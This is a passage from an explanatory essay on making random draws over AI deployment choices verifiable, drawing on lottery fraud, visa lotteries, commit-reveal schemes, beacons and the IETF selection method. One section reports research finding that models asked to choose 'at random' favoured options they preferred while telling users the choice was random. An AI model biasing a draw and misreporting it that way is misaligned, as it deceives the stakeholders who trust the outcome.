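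The association normally sent its software to outside experts for checking, but investigators found that a file on Wisconsin's machines differed from the one the experts would have received. Rhodes said that Tipton had prepared the altered version on camera while an outside auditor watched online. Checking a program therefore helps little unless someone also confirms that the same program runs in the draw.

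Statistics wouldn't have helped much either, since only four Wisconsin draws in three years met the conditions that made the numbers predictable. The need to collect a prize exposed the scheme. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's judgment in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, someone bought a ticket in Des Moines in December 2010 that won $16.5 million, and nobody claimed it for almost a year. A Canadian man then said he had bought it, but his account didn't match the shop's video. Later a New York lawyer submitted the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize, little more than an hour before the deadline. The lottery refused to pay, and the lawyer withdrew the claim. In October 2014 investigators released part of the video, and an employee of the Maine lottery recognised Tipton.

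By then Iowa had wiped the computers it used in 2010. Wisconsin had kept its machines in locked storage, so a consultant was able to recreate the conditions of the suspect draws on them and got the same winning numbers. Iowa officials had also tossed a coin before each draw to choose between two machines, but this gives no protection if both run the same altered software.

CBS News' *Former lottery computer programmer admits he rigged jackpots* reports that Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted to manipulating the software. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned an earlier conviction the same month because the state had taken too long to investigate, but the plea deal meant the ruling had little practical effect, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. Tipton served more than five years in prison, and the court ordered $2.2 million in restitution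 to four states, according to the Associated Press' *Eddie Tipton, convicted in Iowa lottery-rigging scheme, is paroled*. The Associated Press' *Lottery players would get refunds under $4.3M settlement* (2019) describes a tentative deal to repay people who had bought tickets for the rigged draws. In the Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*, the Colorado Lottery, one of the victims, said it used number generators from an independent supplier, certified by two testing firms.

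A rigged deployment draw would be harder to catch than Tipton's fraud. Tipton needed an accomplice to present a winning ticket, whereas a company that rigged a draw in favour of open release would have no prize to claim and would release its system as the rules required. A developer could also gain far more from an early launch than Tipton made from jackpots. At the least, the people who write the software for a draw should have no stake in the result, and someone independent should keep the machine and its code afterwards.

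### Extra entries and unequal odds

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs. When employers register more workers than the annual limit allows, the immigration agency draws lots. The agency used to treat every registration as a separate entry, so if the draw selected 25% of entries, a worker registered by one employer had a 25% chance and a worker registered by four had about 68%. Workers could legally have several genuine offers, but the agency came to suspect that some companies were working together to enter the same people repeatedly.

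For the H-1B draw held in 2023, the agency counted about 759,000 eligible registrations, including about 409,000 for workers with more than one. From 2024 it entered each worker once, however many employers had registered them, as Employer Law Report's *New Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) describes. Eligible registrations fell to about 470,000, including about 47,000 for workers with more than one. The number of individual workers hardly changed, which suggests that the new rule removed extra registrations and discouraged few real applicants.

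The draw gave every registration the same chance, as designed, but the agency had wanted to treat workers equally. Random ballot has the same weakness if a stakeholder can register extra delegates, and better randomness wouldn't fix it. The organisers have to decide who counts as one stakeholder and check the list before the draw.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) then replaced the equal draw with odds that favor higher-paid workers. Under the equal draw, a worker's chance of selection averaged about 30%, according to Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery* (2025). Now a worker at the lowest of four wage levels gets one entry and a worker at the highest gets four, but nobody can win twice, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds*. The department finished the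 first weighted draw by 31 March 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

An earlier Department of Homeland Security rule, *Modification of Registration Requirement for Petitioners Seeking To File Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2021), would generally have selected the highest wage levels first and used a lottery mainly at the level where the visas ran out. A federal court struck it down before the agency could use it, because the official behind it was not lawfully serving as acting secretary. The later weighted draw is a compromise between ranking people by pay and giving them all the same chance.

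It also shows that an honest draw does little to establish whether the odds are fair. Somebody had to decide that a high wage was worth four entries, and a critic could ask why it wasn't two or ten. If a developer gave its largest customers four ballots each and a patients' group one, the patients would have good reason to reject the draw even if it were run flawlessly.

### Draws that people gave up, and one that lasted

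Some lotteries ended even though nobody had found a fault in the draw. *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2020) gives several examples from education. In 2009 French-speaking Belgium began allocating places at oversubscribed high schools by lot, under what some parents and journalists called the "lottery law". The policy lasted a year. France used lots to break ties for university places, then switched to a system with many more criteria. When the English city of Brighton and Hove adopted a school lottery, the Conservative Party, then in opposition, promised to ban such lotteries nationally. It never banned them, but they hadn't spread by the time the paper was written.

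Getting rid of a lottery doesn't always replace chance with good reasons. The French universities don't publish the weights they give to the new criteria, and Bouacida and Foucart think this lets the universities choose almost arbitrarily. An applicant who loses a draw at least knows why. A developer that abandoned a draw between two similar release plans in favour of "expert judgement" might likewise make the decision less open without making it better.

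Lotteries have been easier to defend where claims are roughly equal. When President Lyndon Johnson proposed a draft lottery in 1967, the argument for it rested on the assumption that all the available men were equally qualified. Congress blocked the plan for two years, but Fienberg writes that its opponents were worried about its effect on recruitment, not its randomness.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, set up its lottery to meet this condition. In 2022 it began a trial with its small research grants, worth up to £10,000. Assessors first decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and if there isn't enough money for all of them, a draw selects the winners. The academy has since reported that the grants reach a wider range of researchers and institutions, but the pool of applicants also changed, so the draw may not be the only cause.

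Lotteries suit grants partly because peer review is largely unpredictable except for the very best and worst proposals, according to research that Bouacida and Foucart cite. A draw among the rest therefore loses little accuracy and can save reviewers a lot of work. The losers can apply again, and a poor choice wastes a modest sum. A developer that screened its release plans before a draw would need a much stricter standard than the academy's assessors, because a mistake could endanger strangers.

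### When the law allows a draw

American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Bouacida and Foucart take this to mean that an agency can never toss a coin, even when it has no reason to prefer one choice over another. But the ban isn't quite so broad, because Congress can order a draw, as it did for diversity visas. When the State Department annulled the results of one visa draw, a district court applied the same test and upheld the decision. It found that the department had a good reason, since the draw hadn't been random.

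An agency can sometimes also adopt a lottery on its own. The H-1B visa lottery came from the immigration agency's own regulations, and a federal court in Oregon upheld it in 2017. But that court deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024. An agency starting a new lottery would now be much safer legally with clear permission from Congress.

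Both visa programmes ration a limited number of places among many applicants. Using a draw to choose a policy is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court expects an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. If a regulator tossed a coin between approving an AI system and banning it, it could explain why it had used a coin but not why the system was safe enough to approve. Bouacida and Foucart cite legal scholars who think the problem is this failure to deliberate, not the equal odds. Judges face a similar rule. The Supreme Court of Virginia condemned a judge for tossing a coin in a custody dispute because it suggested that courts ignore the evidence and the law.

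The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015) that even a coin toss can be rational when an agency has a good reason to decide now but no good reason to prefer either option. This can happen when nobody can estimate the odds of each option's possible outcomes. Vermeule argues that courts should then accept an arbitrary choice instead of pushing the agency to invent a justification. They could still ask whether the agency had made a reasonable effort to find out more.

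This argument is about how courts ought to behave, so an agency that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. It fits small choices best, such as whether companies must report an incident within 14 days or 15. It rarely fits the release of a powerful model, since more testing is usually possible and the model can stay unreleased in the meantime. To rely on it for a release, a regulator would have to show that further tests were unlikely to help and that waiting would cause serious harm.

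A regulator with the legal authority could still use lotteries for narrower purposes, such as allocating a few places in a supervised trial among equally qualified companies or choosing which systems to inspect each month. It should base approvals on evidence. If a developer planned to hold its own lottery, the regulator should assess every option as though it were certain to win, because an unlawful release is still unlawful if it has only a 10% chance of being drawn.

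The ban on arbitrary action applies to government agencies, so a private developer can generally choose between two lawful options however it likes, unless a contract restricts the choice. But the draw wouldn't protect the company if something went wrong. If a released system helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, a court hearing a negligence claim would consider whether the release was reasonable given what the company knew. Before the draw, the company should write down why each option is safe enough and why it has no good reason to prefer one of them. It should remove any option for which it can't do this.

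## How outsiders can check a draw

A developer that has written down why every option is safe enough still has to persuade outsiders that the draw between the options was honest. A single result can't show that, so outsiders have to check the procedure.

For outsiders to be able to check a draw, the organisers need to publish everything that affects the result before the draw, while nobody can predict the random number. Nobody should be able to influence the number afterwards, and anyone should be able to repeat the calculation from the published data and get the same result.

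### From a random number to a decision

In the running example, random ballot gives open release a 45% chance, withholding 35% and staged release 20%. The organisers can take a large random number, divide it by 100 and look at the remainder, which is between 0 and 99. They might announce that 0 to 44 means open release, 45 to 79 means withholding and 80 to 99 means staged release.

IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) supplies a real number to try this on. The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, sets technical standards for the internet and draws lots every year to fill a committee. In base 16, the first random number in its July 2026 draw was 261963A44BD1D6F44FA4E3D3878CC75C. Dividing it by 100 leaves 80, so staged release wins. But the same number gives a different winner if the organisers list the options in another order:

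| Order of the options | Open | Withheld | Staged | Winner with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, withheld, staged | 0–44 | 45–79 | 80–99 | Staged |
| Open, staged, withheld | 0–44 | 65–99 | 45–64 | Withheld |
| Withheld, staged, open | 55–99 | 0–34 | 35–54 | Open |

All three orders give every option its correct probability. But someone who could choose the order after seeing the number could pick the winner, so the organisers have to publish the order before the number is drawn.

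The random number also has to be large. If it ranged only from 0 to 255, remainders up to 55 would each come up three times and the rest only twice, giving open release a 53% chance instead of 45%. With a number as long as the IETF's, the error is far too small to matter.

### When several parties supply the number

If the developer alone generates the number, outsiders must trust that it is random. Instead, several stakeholders could generate it together. For example, a developer, a regulator and a hospital could each choose a whole number from 0 to 99 and use the last two digits of the sum. If one of them chooses evenly at random and the others choose without knowing that number, every result is equally likely.

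If the parties announce their numbers in turn, though, the last to speak can choose the total. A method called commit-and-reveal prevents this. Each party first publishes a fingerprint of its number, made with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can practically reverse or match with a different text. Each party adds a long secret string to its number before making the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could find the number by trying all 100 possibilities. Once all the fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers and secret strings, and everyone checks that they match the fingerprints.

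The last party to reveal can no longer change its number, but it can refuse to reveal it. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes this as hitting "the reset button". Alice waits for Bob to reveal, works out the result and claims a system failure if she doesn't like it. Suppose the developer reveals last and wants open release. If the others agree to one redraw when a number is missing, the developer's chance of getting open release rises from 45% to about 70%. Leaving out the missing number gives it the same chance, because it can choose between the total with its number and the total without it.

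The Ethereum blockchain has a version of this problem because it builds its random numbers from a series of contributions. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that someone who controls the last $k$ contributions can choose among $2^k$ results. A developer who controlled the last three would have eight results to choose from, and a better than 99% chance that at least one favoured open release.

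Deposits can discourage parties from withholding their numbers. In the example with one restart, withholding after a bad result gives the developer a 45% chance of open release. If releasing early were worth $10 million to the developer, the deposit would have to be more than $4.5 million. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses a first round of contributions to randomise the order in which parties reveal their numbers, so that nobody can arrange to go last. Other designs let a majority of the parties recover a missing number, but these fail if the majority is dishonest. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages can fully prevent bias when half the parties may cheat.

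*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) points out another weakness: nobody can tell from the record whether a contribution was random. A regulator with a faulty number generator looks just like an honest regulator, but its contribution may not make the total any harder to predict.

A verifiable delay function is another way to deal with withholding. It is a calculation that takes a long time even on fast computers, because each step needs the result of the one before, but its answer is quick to check. The parties might have ten minutes to reveal their numbers, and the organisers would then put the total through a calculation that takes an hour. By the time the developer could know the result, it would be too late to withhold its number. Someone with much faster hardware than the organisers expected could still get the answer early, so the calculation has to take much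 longer than the reveal period.

### Public beacons

Stakeholders can avoid most of this by using a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. The organisers announce in advance which number they will use, such as the one for noon next Friday. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. It signs each number and links it to the one before, so any later change would show. Users still have to trust that nobody at NIST sees the numbers early or selects among several before publishing.

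A beacon called drand divides that trust among many organisations. The League of Entropy, which operates it, had 23 machines when drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability* (2023) introduced a faster version of the service. The machines jointly create a secret key, and no single machine knows all of it. In each round, more than half of them use their parts of the key to sign the round's number, and their partial signatures combine into one signature that anyone can check. The random number is a hash of that signature.

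The signature for a given round is the same whichever machines take part, so an operator can't change the number by refusing, though the beacon stops if too many refuse. The main risk is that more than half the operators could secretly work together to calculate future numbers in advance.

A verifiable random function lets a single key holder run a draw that outsiders can check. The holder combines a secret key with a public input, such as next week's lottery numbers, and publishes the output with a proof that it used the right key. Each input has only one valid output, so the holder can't choose a convenient one. But it can refuse to publish, and if it learned the input early, it would also know the result early.

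### How the IETF draws its committee

For a one-off decision, the results of ordinary public lotteries may be enough. The IETF uses them to pick, from a pool of volunteers, the ten voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), also known as RFC 3797, describes the method. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers, name the future lotteries whose results they will use and specify the calculation. Once the lotteries have taken place, anyone can work out who has been selected, and an independent web page, the *IETF NOMCOM Selection Calculator*, does the arithmetic.

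On 8 July 2026, in IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the committee's chair named four lottery draws due over the following days: the American Powerball, EuroMillions, and lotteries in New Zealand and Western Australia. The chair later sorted each draw's winning numbers, joined them all into one string and hashed it with a counter to get a series of large random numbers. The first, from the example above, leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 168, the number of volunteers. Since remainders start at 0, this selected the 21st person on the list. The chair divided the second number by 167 to choose among the remaining volunteers, and so on.

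A small change to the list can change who is selected. If the organisers had removed one name before the calculation, they would have divided the first number by 167 and selected the 45th person on the new list. Eastlake therefore recommends never changing the list after publication. If an ineligible person wins, the organisers skip them and take the next.

The lotteries used as sources should also take place after the period for contesting the list has ended. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) records that in 2025 some were due to take place during that period, and that the chair moved them all to later dates after complaints. Eastlake also advises using three or four sources and making the last one very hard to influence or predict. In 2026 the last was New Zealand's lottery, which could supply more than 18 million different sets of numbers. Share prices have worked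 badly as sources, because a trading suspension or a change in rounding can leave people unsure which figure to use.

Eastlake (2024) proposed an update under the same title, with a stronger hash function. The existing calculation ranks everyone, so a winner can see who is next and give that person the seat by declining it. The update would let organisers add fresh randomness before choosing a replacement. The draft expired in December 2024, and the IETF was still using the 2004 method in 2026.

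The 2004 document also mentions a draw that selected an option instead of people. In February 2003, the body that manages internet identifiers used an earlier version of the method to choose "xn--" as the prefix for domain names in non-Latin scripts. Nobody had much reason to care which prefix won, but the draw kept it secret until the last moment so that speculators couldn't register valuable names early. A developer could use the same method to choose among equally good launch dates if knowing the date in advance would give some customers an advantage.

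### What quantum computers change

Two results published in 2025 give stronger evidence that a number is truly random. In the first, a team from JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and several research institutions sent a quantum computer problems that an ordinary computer couldn't have solved in the few seconds allowed. The team later used supercomputers to check a sample of the answers and certified more than 71,000 random bits. The method suits a customer who distrusts the machine's owner, but most stakeholders couldn't repeat a check that needs supercomputers.

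The second, from NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder, is a public beacon that generates random numbers by measuring pairs of entangled photons. The measurements on each pair agree more often than any instructions fixed in advance could explain, which shows that the results didn't exist beforehand. The beacon produced a number in 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts and publishes a record that others can check for tampering.

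These methods remove the need to trust that a device is random. This is a small gain for a deployment draw, because choosing among three options at 45%, 35% and 20% uses only about 1.5 bits of randomness, which lottery balls can easily provide.

Quantum computers could also weaken some beacons. drand's signatures rely on an elliptic-curve problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a machine could work out the group's secret key from its public key and calculate every future number. They couldn't change a number, because each round has only one valid signature, but a developer that knew Friday's number on Monday could choose an order of options that made its favourite win. Quantum computers have much less effect on hash functions, so organisers can guard against this by hashing the beacon's number together with the results of a lottery held later.

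### Why the AI mediator should not make the draw

Language models are bad at picking an option according to set odds, which is a problem for the simplest kind of draw, where the mediator that collected the preferences and calculated the odds also picks the option. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. In one task, which was close to a lottery between two options with a 70% chance of one result, seven models missed the target by about 30 percentage points.

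In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered "heads" to 85% of requests for a coin flip and chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. If the numbers 1 to 45 had stood for open release, open release would have won at least 78% of the time. When the model was told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in just over half its answers, which would also have meant open release.

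Much of this bias seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the exact probability of each number for 15 models before and after that training, and every model's choices became less even. After training, the models almost never chose multiples of ten. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found with coin tosses that the bias can also depend on the language of the request.

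A bias toward 42 is at least unrelated to the options. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a bias that could matter much more in a dispute. They asked models to score 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to choose between two of them completely at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activities it had scored highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and selection. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could use a clock for randomness, and to 0.14 when it could use a fair coin.

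The clock helped less because the model often read the time before deciding which activity an even number stood for. In a deployment draw, changing the order of the options can likewise change the winner. The models usually told users that the choice was random. Two Claude models showed no bias when they reasoned at the highest setting, but assistants are likely to have stronger leanings about releasing AI systems than about nightclubs and hiking.

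Models are better at making random choices if someone gives them a random number. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models could reliably use one to make a choice with the right odds. When the models wrote code to generate their own numbers, the results sometimes repeated, apparently because the system restarted the generator from the same point each time.

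Newer models may well become good at picking random numbers, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether a developer had asked its model once or kept asking until it gave the desired answer. A mediator can explain the odds, but the number should come from a public source, and a few lines of ordinary code can turn it into a result.

### Playing a game instead of tossing a coin

The computer scientist Toby Walsh would replace the random draw with a game played by the stakeholders. He had helped update a system for matching donated organs with patients after doctors in Germany falsified records, and the new system had to be free of chance so that auditors could check it. In *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, Walsh (2023) replaces chance with a game in random ballot and other methods.

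With 100 stakeholders, each would submit a whole number from 0 to 99 along with a ballot. The organisers would then add up the numbers. A total ending in 00 would select the first ballot on the list, 01 the second, and so on. That ballot's first choice would win, and anyone could check the sum.

If at least two people choose their numbers uniformly at random, nobody can improve their chances by choosing a different number, because at least one other person's number is still random, and that is enough to make the total random. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite option either. Choosing randomly and reporting honestly is therefore an equilibrium, in which each option has the same odds as under random ballot.

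Outside that equilibrium, the game is easy to exploit. If 99 stakeholders use the same AI delegate and it always submits 42, their numbers add up to 4,158. The remaining stakeholder, who is last on the list, can submit 41 to make the total 4,199, which selects their own ballot. The game is therefore not strategyproof, unlike random ballot. People asked for a single number also have favourites. Ansari reports that in four older studies, 28% of those who chose a digit picked 7, although Walsh cites evidence that people can be very unpredictable in competitive games.

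Everyone also has to submit their number without seeing the others. Doing this online requires commitments, which bring back the problem of the party that refuses to reveal its number. The organisers could avoid this by collecting the numbers openly and adding the result of a public lottery held afterwards. The stakeholders would still take part, but nobody could calculate which number to submit or know when withholding one would help.

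Taking part could make the method more popular, since participants in the earlier cash experiments liked a lottery better when they chose their own bets. But nobody seems to have tested Walsh's game on real stakeholders. The game also wouldn't satisfy people who want the decision to rest on reasons, because the sum of 100 arbitrary numbers is no better a reason than a coin toss.

### Whether checking makes a draw acceptable

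No published experiment seems to have varied only whether people could check a draw. Indirect evidence suggests that being able to check a draw isn't enough to make people like it. Rio's housing programme and the cash experiments both used official lottery numbers that anyone could look up, and many people still disliked the draw.

The IETF's experience is more encouraging. Nobody challenged the first round of its 2026 selection during the objection period, and Mishra (2026), in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers*, later announced that all ten members had accepted. But the volunteers belonged to an organisation full of engineers and were competing for committee work. A patients' group that lost a draw over the release of a risky AI system would have more reason to be angry and might not be able to follow the calculation.

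Verification should most reassure people who would accept an honest draw but don't trust the developer to hold one. It doesn't address objections to the options or the odds. Most people won't check a draw themselves, so they have to trust someone who does. This favours simple methods, because more stakeholders can follow lottery balls and a division than a signature on an elliptic curve, even if the signature gives a stronger guarantee.

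### What a proof does not cover

A draw can pass every check and still be unfair because of decisions made before it. For example, if three options have equal chances, the organisers can raise the chance of staged release from a third to a half by listing two nearly identical versions of it.

The probabilities can be wrong too. Open release should get the numbers 0 to 44 only if 45 of the 100 ballots named it. Publishing the ballots under code numbers would let each stakeholder find their own and let anyone count them all. It wouldn't show that the right people had ballots, or that giving each person one ballot was fair.

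Even the IETF's draw requires some human judgement. The IETF allows at most two committee members from the same employer. Five of the first 13 people selected in 2026 worked for companies in the Huawei group that were listed under different names. The chair had to decide whether these companies, including a subsidiary in Ireland, counted as the same employer, and skipped three of the five people.

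Repeated draws are probably the easiest way to cheat. The newer drand service publishes a number every three seconds, so a developer that promised to use "a number from Friday" would have 28,800 to choose from. It could also prepare five verifiable draws and publicise only one that favoured open release. If each draw had a 45% chance of favouring open release, the developer would have a 95% chance of getting at least one that did. To prevent this, the organisers should register a single draw with an independent body and name the exact source and time. They also need to say in advance what happens if the source fails, because a second draw after a disputed first one gives somebody another chance to get the result they wanted.
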